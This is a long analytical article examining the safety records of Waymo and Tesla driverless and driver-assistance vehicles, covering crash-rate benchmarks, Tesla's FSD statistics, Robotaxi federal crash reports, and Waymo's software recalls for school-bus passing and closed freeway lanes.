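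The 42 percent figure concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash, so it doesn't mean that 42 percent of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. A rough adjustment is to assume that all of Waymo's crashes would have caused injuries as often as those with someone on board. Waymo would then have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, or about 72 percent fewer than human drivers instead of 82 percent fewer.

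Waymo acknowledges that empty cars explain part of the benefit but doubts that they explain most of it, since its count includes people hurt outside its cars. Its airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes. For crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags deployed, the reduction is 95 percent. This is a strong reply because having no one inside doesn't make an impact less severe. The insurance results are also less sensitive to empty cars, since a driver's own injuries don't normally lead to a third-party claim against that driver.

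### Dawn, dusk and turns

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about some conditions. It matched each of 548 California crashes involving automated vehicles with five human-driven crashes at the same or a similar location, and controlled for day of the week and time of day. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.99 for turns. For most other conditions it was below 1, including 0.34 for rain and 0.46 for rear-end crashes.

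Every case in the study is a crash, so these ratios describe the mix of crashes, not the risk per mile. If automated cars did a larger share of their driving at dusk than human drivers did, they would have a larger share of their crashes then, even if they drove equally well. Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the ratios as differences in risk, and suggest that changing light may confuse the sensors.

The dawn and dusk result is also fragile. Its interval runs from 2.6 to 10.8. In the study's full data, which include driver-assistance systems, only 3.5 percent of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 percent of human drivers' crashes. Controlling for time of day removes much of the difference between daylight and twilight, so the estimate may depend on relatively few crashes.

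The study also includes crashes in which a person was driving the automated vehicle. A person was driving in 72 percent of the rear-end crashes where an automated vehicle hit the car ahead.

The result for turns doesn't necessarily contradict Jang's. If an automated car hesitates halfway through a right turn and the driver behind runs into it, Abdel-Aty and Ding would count that as a crash during a turn, but Jang would not count it as a crash during a turn across traffic. Waymo's 96 percent reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections is better evidence about its current cars, because it accounts for mileage. Waymo's safety page gives no separate rates for dawn and dusk, so the question about changing light remains open.

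## What Tesla's own figures and crash reports show

Researchers outside Waymo have compared its crash record with their own data. They can't do the same for Tesla's FSD (Supervised), because Tesla publishes only summary figures, not the underlying crash and mileage data. But Tesla does describe its method in enough detail for readers to identify the main errors. For the Robotaxi service, the crash reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA provide a second source.

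### The claim for FSD (Supervised)

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer. That figure combined FSD with Autopilot, which people use mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figure in November, and the claim fell to seven times, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company, reports that a year later Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

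Tesla reports its results as miles per major collision. The first two figures in the table date from mid-2026 and come from EVANNEX, a shop for Tesla accessories. The other two come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Active safety features include automatic emergency braking.

| Group | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
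| --- | --- | --- |
| Teslas using FSD (Supervised) | 5.5 million | 0.18 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| US average, by Tesla's calculation | 660,000 | 1.52 |

By these figures, FSD does about eight times better than the average American vehicle but only 2.5 times better than a manually driven Tesla with active safety features.

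### How Tesla calculates the American average

Tesla takes its definition of a collision from a federal rule on crash recorders, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the American average, Tesla instead uses police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. According to its methodology page, it divides the miles driven by all vehicles in the country by the number of vehicles in those crashes, using a federal sample scaled up to national totals.

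Suppose a pickup rear-ends a sedan, no airbags deploy, and a tow truck takes the sedan away. Both vehicles count towards the American average. If the pickup had been a Tesla using FSD, Tesla would not have counted the crash as a major collision.

Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla could have done this itself, because the federal data record airbag deployments. Tesla's tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold, and two other researchers agreed with the calculation. The same correction would raise the American average in the table from 660,000 miles to about 2 million, making FSD's figure about 2.8 times the average. It would also put manually driven Teslas with active safety features barely ahead of the average vehicle, although the Teslas are much newer. This suggests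 the corrected figures still aren't fully comparable, perhaps because Tesla also counts crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired.

The error carries over into Tesla's other comparisons. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so Tesla assumes that the average driver's crash rates on the two differ in the same proportion as those of manually driven Teslas. It estimates minor collisions in a similar way:

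US minor rate = US major rate × (minor ÷ major collisions in manually driven Teslas)

If the US rate for major collisions is three times too high, the rate for minor collisions will be too, so the claim that FSD has far fewer minor collisions than the average driver is not separate evidence.

Some of Tesla's other choices make its cars look worse in the comparison. Police records miss many crashes, while Tesla's cars report their own, so human drivers look safer than they are. This effect is smaller for crashes that need a tow truck than for minor ones.

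Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. Five seconds should cover most cases in which the software leaves a driver no time to react, since a car at 30 mph travels about 67 metres in that time. But if the software stops in a bad place and the driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later while moving the car, Tesla counts that as a manual crash.

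A crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it, and two senators cite reports that this has happened in several fatal crashes (letter published by Senator Markey's office, 2026). Still, a rough check suggests that Tesla's figure for FSD is not far off. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes in Tesla's federal driver-assistance reports for January to September 2026. Early in the year, Tesla drivers were covering more than 20 million miles a day with FSD, or about 5.5 billion miles over nine months at that pace. That is one airbag crash every 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's 5.5 million, even though the federal count includes Autopilot and uses the longer window. Both figures depend on Tesla's telemetry, so they would miss the same crashes. But the main problem with the headline claim is the human average it compares FSD with.

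### FSD compared with manually driven Teslas

The Teslas in these statistics are 4.1 years old on average, while American vehicles overall average 12.8 years and are less likely to have automatic emergency braking. Tesla avoids this problem by comparing FSD with its own manually driven cars, and calls this the most direct and valid comparison. In the evidence it prepared for European regulators, Tesla reports that cars using FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

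Separating crashes by road type matters because FSD drivers do most of their miles on highways. In Tesla's October 2026 report, 42 percent of FSD miles were on other roads, up from 36 percent a year earlier. If crashes were five times as common per mile off the highway, drivers who did 42 percent of their miles there would have 29 percent fewer crashes per mile than equally good drivers who did 70 percent there.

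Tesla's older Autopilot figures look less favourable after adjusting for road type and driver age. In its first report, in 2018, Tesla reported one crash every 3.35 million miles with Autopilot and one every 1.92 million without it, compared with a national average of one every 481,000 miles, according to InsideEVs. The transportation researcher Noah Goodall later reanalysed Tesla's early reports, in which Autopilot's crash rate was 43 percent lower than that of Teslas with only active safety features. Adjusting for freeway driving reduced the difference to 10 percent. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for age would raise the reported crash rates by 11 percent, because Tesla owners tend to belong to safer age groups.

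Even on a single type of road, drivers decide when to use FSD. Research suggests that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Suppose half of the crash risk lies in the hardest tenth of miles, and drivers always switch FSD off there. FSD would then cover 90 percent of the miles and half of the crashes, so its crash rate per mile would be 44 percent lower than that of owners who never use it, even if the software made no difference. That is within the range Tesla reports. Nobody outside the company knows how strong this effect really is.

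Tesla could settle much of this with an experiment. It could give FSD to a random half of a large group of owners for a few months, then compare all crashes in the two halves, including those with the system off. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD would then not bias the comparison.

Tesla also reports that customers in five European countries drove 63 million miles with FSD and had 4.1 times fewer crashes (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*). The same problem of choice applies to these customers. Tesla's engineers also drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without any collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Manually driven Teslas in the United States would average about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so zero is weak evidence.

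All of these figures describe a driver and FSD together, although Tesla has data that would help separate the two. Former employees told Reuters that screens in a Tesla office in Utah displayed the miles between driver interventions, and one said the number went up and down "like the stock market" without consistent improvement. This measure is imperfect, but it is better evidence about the software than airbag crashes are. Tesla's published figures are compatible with FSD making its users' driving somewhat safer, but they don't support the "nine times" claim.

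### The senators' request for proof

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. They asked whether the agency had ever evaluated the statistics or requested the data behind them, and set a deadline of 6 July. They also urged it to make companies disclose their mileage, their fleet size and the method behind any public safety claim.

The senators addressed their letter to NHTSA. Kirkham (2026) reported that the agency said it was reviewing the letter and that Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Neither appears to have answered publicly since. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's claims a month earlier, the agency referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The FTC declined to comment.

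The closest thing to a reply is Tesla's methodology page, which was already online in March. Tesla concedes there that differences between the data sources could raise or lower the American average. It still calls the improvement with FSD "clear and undeniable", because manually driven Teslas also crash more often than those using FSD. That comparison answers the objection about car age but not the one about when drivers switch the system on.

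Tesla has also used the disputed figures abroad. A Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. The estimate is for the United States and assumes that Teslas using FSD replace every vehicle there, including trucks and motorcycles.

### Robotaxi miles with and without a monitor

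The Robotaxi figures come from several kinds of driving:

| Miles | Distance | Crashes in federal reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With monitors, Austin, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | About 800,000 (estimate) | 14 |
| Driverless, 22 January to 30 September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | 24 |
| Covered by Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, to 18 October 2026 | 3.1 million | No separate count |
| "Autonomous", to 2 December 2026 | Over 10 million | No separate count |

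The figure of 24 driverless crashes is Motorhead's tally of the federal reports. Adding 19 crashes with monitors on board brings the total to 43. This fits with other counts. Bloomberg counted 14 monitored crashes in February, and *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, by BASENOR, another accessories shop, counted 17 by March. In November Electrek put the total at more than 40.

The number of driverless Robotaxi crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August, then fell to six in September. Tesla's mileage announcements imply that the fleet drove about half a million miles in August and twice that in September, so the rate fell from roughly 20 crashes per million miles to 6. This decline does not fit Motorhead's argument that crashes have grown faster than miles, although such small numbers make any trend uncertain.

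### Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report

Tesla published its first safety report on the service on 22 October 2026. It covers 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a brief Chinese news item. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

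The 3.1 million miles cover a period starting on 22 January, when Tesla began counting driverless miles, and the total is consistent with the growth of that count. 凤凰网 also describes the 608,130 miles from Dallas as driven without a monitor. However, DoNews includes California among the states, where Tesla's cars still had monitors, so some of the total may have been supervised.

If there really were no injuries, this is a strong result. At the rate of Tesla's human benchmark, the fleet would be expected to have nine injury crashes, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 8,000. The 95 percent interval implies a reduction in injury crashes of at least 59 percent. For airbag crashes, of which four were expected, the lower bound on the reduction is only 8 percent.

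Tesla's claim of zero injuries doesn't fit the federal reports, in which Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to hospital. The two accounts are compatible only if Tesla left that crash out or defined injuries more narrowly than the federal form does. Compton reported that Tesla told investors in July of "zero notable incidents" in its driverless miles, but by the end of that month the federal reports contained nine driverless crashes. Tesla may have considered all nine too minor to be notable, but a measure that depends on the company's judgement can't be compared with other companies' figures.

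With one injury crash instead of none, the smallest reduction in the interval would be 38 percent. The result would hold with two more injury crashes but not with three. Injuries can also be reported late. Tesla added a hospitalization to its report on a July 2025 crash five months after filing it, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

Tesla's driverless cars had nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, or 2.9 per million, slightly below the human benchmark of 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. But Tesla's taxis mostly stayed off the road late at night. DoNews gives their hours as 6 am to midnight, and the Dallas service did not run around the clock until November. Since the hours after midnight are the most dangerous, a benchmark based on the whole day would make Tesla's cars look safer relative to human drivers than they are. The early evidence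 suggests that Tesla's driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but a few missing crashes or a modest error in the benchmark could overturn that conclusion.

### Why "one crash every 57,000 miles" is misleading

Tesla's critics have also relied on a bad comparison. In February 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's Robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, while human drivers crash about once every 500,000. The Tesla figure comes from dividing 800,000 miles by 14 crashes (Fortune, 2026). About 700,000 of those miles were paid miles driven through November, and the rest were estimated. All 14 crashes happened with monitors on board, so they are not evidence about driverless cars.

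The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as a human crash:

| Human baseline | Miles between events | How much worse Tesla looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 8.8 times |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 303,000 | 5.3 times |
| Tesla's own average, including minor collisions | 229,000 | 4.0 times |
| Crashes including unreported ones | 200,000 | 3.5 times |

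EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) acknowledges that the first baseline is a poor match and gives the last one as an alternative, as does TechSpot. But even the last baseline is unlikely to include every kind of contact that Tesla must report. For example, one Cybercab touched an SUV at 0.4 mph, and a human driver who did that would probably drive on without reporting it.

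Waymo also looks bad by this method. Electrek divided 125 million driverless miles by the 1,267 Waymo crashes in the federal data and got one crash every 98,600 miles. Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in about 2 million miles, or one every 83,000 miles, with an uncertainty interval from 56,000 to 130,000. Waymo's rate falls within that range, so these crude counts don't show a difference between the two companies. The Waymo count also includes crashes with employees at the wheel and minor bumps from before the reporting rules changed, both of which make Waymo look worse.

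A fairer estimate would count only the crashes that meet IIHS's reasonable-person test, as 22 percent did across all companies. If the same share of Tesla's 14 monitored crashes met it, about three would count, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with IIHS's human rate of 3.48 for the Austin area. The apparent ninefold difference almost disappears, but with only three crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to three times that rate.

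If the same share of the driverless cars' crashes were reportable, they would have had about five reportable crashes in 2 million miles. That is a quarter below the human rate in Austin, with an interval from 77 percent below to 68 percent above. The share may also be wrong for Tesla, because it comes from years when companies had to report more of their trivial contacts. If 40 percent of Tesla's crashes were reportable, its rate would be 38 percent above the human rate.

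To do better, an analyst would need to read each crash report and apply the test to Tesla's own cases. They would also need Tesla's driverless miles by city, road type and time of day, and a human benchmark weighted to match. Tesla's safety report gives some of this mileage data. Even with perfect data, five reportable crashes would be too few for a precise answer, though at its October pace the fleet adds another 2 million miles in about a month.

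### The Cybercab crashes

The federal data published by mid-November included eight crashes involving the Cybercab, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the cars were driverless, and the other four had a steering wheel, pedals and a person supervising.

The driverless cars were travelling at no more than about 5 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The incidents in the federal data include hitting a pothole, being struck in a parking lot and being rear-ended in traffic. The supervised crashes happened at higher speeds, including one at 53 mph in Florida.

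The accounts disagree about injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that involved a hospital visit, while Webtekno attributes both reported injuries to higher-speed tests with a driver. Tesla doesn't appear to have published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so these crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate. They also can't show whether the Cybercab is better or worse than the Model Y.

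### What Tesla withholds from its crash reports

In February 2026, Tesla was still redacting the written account of every crash it reported to NHTSA, saying the accounts were "confidential business information", a legal label for material that could help competitors. EVXL noted that Waymo and other automated vehicle developers, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro, published theirs. Their example weakens Tesla's argument, since a description of who hit whom reveals little about how the software works. NHTSA's chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims, and the senators asked why the agency had let Tesla redact so much.

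Without the written accounts, outsiders can't tell whether a Tesla hit a stationary car or another driver ran into the Tesla. They also can't apply IIHS's test of which crashes a driver would have reported. Motorhead found five Robotaxi crashes in which a remote employee was driving. In two of them, only the written account showed this, because Tesla had not marked a remote operator on the form.

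Motorhead could read those accounts because Tesla changed its practice in 2026. By May, BASENOR was describing individual Robotaxi crashes from the public record and crediting a new "transparency step". The change did not extend to customers' cars, and in October Lambert was still working from a redacted report on the fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 236 reported crashes in July, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*).

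## Defects found in driverless fleets after release

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still repeat a particular dangerous mistake, especially if the mistake has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Most of these incidents don't appear in the crash comparisons because there was no collision.

### Passing stopped school buses

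When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights go off and the sign folds back. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo approached a stopped bus from a side street, waited briefly, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

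Other reports soon followed. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, which sometimes caused the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path. Earlier versions also moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles, but without this problem. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first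 incident it knows of happened on 22 September.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and its Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 cars. The recall report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

By then the Austin district had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout took 12 days. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools when children were boarding or leaving buses. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall.

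NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a bus on the other side of the road. The car then sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. A slow rollout can't explain this case. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

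On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to check whether the fix was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, points out that the agency is keeping the total confidential. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March.

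The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles, while Waymo drove roughly 115 million miles between the fix and the end of June 2026. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the rate per mile would have fallen by about three-quarters. But a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and in this hypothetical case 30 school buses carrying children would still have encountered cars that Waymo considered repaired.

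### Checking a repair to learned behaviour

The school-bus rule is simple, but a car has to apply it in many different situations. The bus may be ahead, oncoming or across a junction. A truck may hide the bus's lights, and other cars may be waiting or driving past. Five such features with four possible values each would give 1,024 combinations, and 20 recorded incidents could cover at most 2 percent of them.

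An engineer could add a line of ordinary code that prevents the car from moving while a school bus's stop arm is out, then check that nothing overrides it, but that line would still depend on a neural network to recognise the bus, the lights and the arm. Replaying the recorded incidents shows whether the new version handles them, but gives weaker evidence about cases that differ in ways nobody has thought to test.

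Before the January incident, Waymo had changed the software so that making way for other vehicles no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. The car did wait, but then moved because a person gave it the wrong answer. It would have passed a test that checked only for the original fault.

Evidence from the road also accumulates slowly. Waymo's fleet received 12 citations with the faulty release, about one every 1.5 million miles. In the 15 days between the end of the rollout and the decision to recall, the fleet would have driven a little over four million miles, enough for about three citations at the old rate. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would have been a 6 percent chance of no citations in that time, and the period included the Thanksgiving school holiday. To show with 95 percent confidence that the fix had cut the rate by nine-tenths, Waymo would have needed about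 45 million miles without a citation, which would have taken more than five months at the fleet's mileage then.

Waymo could learn faster by counting encounters with stopped buses instead of miles, and it could stage many more of these encounters on a test track. It told Axios in December 2025 that it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these encounters. That may well be right, given how many human drivers passed the bus in January, but the recall report contains no rate for either group.

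### Closed lanes, floods and barriers

A second repair also failed to stop the behaviour it addressed. In April 2026, six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars identify and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

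Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then updated the fleet in June so cars would recognise construction zones better and slow down if they might be in one. On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get past police who were holding back traffic.

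California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones posed an imminent hazard (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also took its cars off freeways in every other market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

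Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove into it at reduced speed. As an interim fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This fix is easier to trust than retraining, provided that the forecasts and maps are right, because the software doesn't have to judge the water correctly. Waymo was still developing the final fix when it filed the report.

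Waymo's earlier recalls concerned objects that its cars hit. In 2024 it recalled 672 cars after one struck a utility pole in Phoenix. The software had underestimated the damage such a collision would do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It applies to software older than the 7 November 2024 release, which replaced the defective software six months before the recall.

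| Recall | Cars | Fault | Remedy | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hitting poles | New software and map changes | No later recall for poles among these cases |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | Software release of November 2024 | No later recall for gates among these cases |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | New software in November 2025 | NHTSA query in November 2026 |
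| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive | Final fix still in development at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | New software in June 2026 | Three more cars entered a closure in November |
| November 2026 | 3,871, by one report | Entering closed freeway lanes | In development | Freeway driving paused |

In several of these cases, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. It detected the bus but drove on to clear the way, and it detected the water but only slowed down. Better sensors would not have helped. Both companies train their networks to make small value judgements like these, and a network that makes them well on average can still give too little weight to a rule that should be absolute.

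### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and her injuries were minor. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 mph before it braked and less than 6 mph at impact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

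The car's emergency response was therefore good, but the model starts from the Waymo's actual speed, so it can't show whether 17 mph was too fast for that street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) focuses the investigation on this question. Children were arriving for school, a crossing guard was on duty and several cars were double-parked.

A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. Under steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount:

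17² − 6² = 253

With the same braking, a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, because the square of its speed would have had to fall by only 225. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded speeds, but it errs in Waymo's favour, since a slower car would also have covered less ground before it began to brake.

Sources disagree on whether the Waymo should have been driving at 15 mph. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the limit at the crash site at 25 mph. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* places the impact about 40 feet past the boundary of an adjacent zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably exceeding a 15 mph school limit moments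 earlier.

### The school-zone petition about Tesla's Robotaxis

A petition has raised a similar question about Tesla's driverless cars, with much less evidence so far. NHTSA received the petition, which alleges that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, on 23 September 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency began evaluating it on 9 October. The evaluation covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the file lists no crashes.

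Anyone can file such a petition, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant it and investigate. Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, or whether human drivers speed more on the same streets. But they are worth taking seriously, since the school-bus investigation of Waymo began with a single media report and led to a recall within two months. Tesla could answer the allegation by publishing its cars' logged speeds in school zones during the hours when the lower limits apply.

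### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Seven Waymos running the same software drove into the same kind of closed lane on one day. Seven human drivers might also follow each other through a gap in the cones, but a software update can introduce the same mistake in driverless cars in both San Francisco and Phoenix. This difference affects how harm is distributed, even if the average is the same.

Suppose a group of 1,000 human drivers and a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars each average ten serious crashes a year. The human drivers' crashes are independent, so the group has between 4 and 16 in nearly every year. The driverless fleet has none in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year an unusual situation triggers a fault that all the cars share and causes 200.

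| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average serious crashes per year | 10 | 10 |
| Typical year | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Worst year in 20, on average | About 16 | 200 |
| Chance of no crashes in five years | Practically zero | 77 percent |

After five years the fleet would probably have a perfect record, and an analyst who treated its miles as independent would conclude that it was far safer than human drivers, even though the two were equally dangerous. The usual confidence intervals fail because the trigger has had only five years in which to occur, however many millions of miles the cars have driven. Hospitals and emergency crews would also find 200 crashes in one week much harder to handle than ten spread over a year.

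Real faults have been far less concentrated than this. A company can also limit the damage by stopping its cars when it notices a fault. If a fault sends 20 cars an hour into closed lanes, stopping the fleet after one hour limits the total to 20 incidents, compared with 480 after a day. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area incidents. A sudden event may leave less time to respond, as when a power cut in San Francisco stopped many Waymos at once.

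The same connection between the cars makes repairs much faster. Waymo installed its school-bus fix on more than 3,000 cars in 12 days and its flood restrictions in one day. No authority could teach 3,000 human drivers to stop for school buses in 12 days, and new drivers would still have to be taught. If a fix works, the whole fleet stops making that mistake, including cars that have never encountered the situation. Over many years, such fixes could make driverless fleets steadily safer in a way that doesn't happen with human drivers.

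That benefit depends on the fix working. An inadequate fix also reaches every car, and it may do extra harm if the company believes the problem is solved and so relaxes its restrictions. Waymo put its cars back on freeways after the June update, and they entered another closed section in November.

### Rare faults or early warnings

Waymo's defenders can reasonably treat these cases as rare faults, because the company's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, including crashes with pedestrians. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, made a similar comparison in a statement to The Robot Report when announcing the school-bus recall, but conceded that "our behavior should be better". Human drivers also pass school buses and hit children near schools, but those incidents don't lead to recalls. A news report about one strange manoeuvre also doesn't show how many crashes the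 cars avoided.

But the averages are weak evidence about these hazards. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it has no bearing on construction zones there. The school-bus violations don't count as crashes. The two districts documented 25 of them, and no one is known to have been hit. Even if one in nine such passes led to a collision, there would be a 5 percent chance of no collisions in 25 passes. The true risk is surely much lower than one in nine, but 25 passes without a known collision do little to show that.

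Regulators have seen related problems at other companies. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). A rare event can also be very serious, as when a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

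The first reading is better supported for Waymo's overall effect on city streets. The known faults would cancel out its advantage there only if they caused hundreds of injury crashes that are missing from the data. The second reading is stronger for freeways, where Waymo has driven much less, and for Tesla, whose driverless fleet has had less time to encounter rare situations. The return of two faults after repairs is more worrying than the original faults, because every company that runs driverless cars will release flawed software at some point and will need to tell whether a fix has worked.

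School buses would be a good place to measure that ability. Austin's buses already carry cameras that record any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. The district and Waymo could publish how many Waymos and how many human-driven cars encountered a stopped bus, and how many of each failed to wait, before and after each update. Outsiders could then compare Waymos with human drivers at the same stops and check whether the repair kept working.

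## Remote staff and safe stopping when no driver is in the car

In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus because a remote employee gave it a wrong answer. Both Waymo and Tesla employ remote staff because driverless cars still meet situations that their software can't resolve. The software then has to stop the car safely, and the remote staff have to get it moving again.

### From a blocked road to a stopped car

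Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street and finds a fallen tree across it. The software has to detect that it has no safe way past. It then brings the car to a minimal risk condition by stopping it in a place it can still reach. The car sends images of the scene with a request for help, and a remote employee might suggest a path around the tree. If the software finds the path safe, the car drives on. Otherwise it waits until the company sends someone to drive or tow it away.

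The sequence starts only if the software detects a problem. If it classifies a closed lane as open, that error does not trigger a stop or a request for help.

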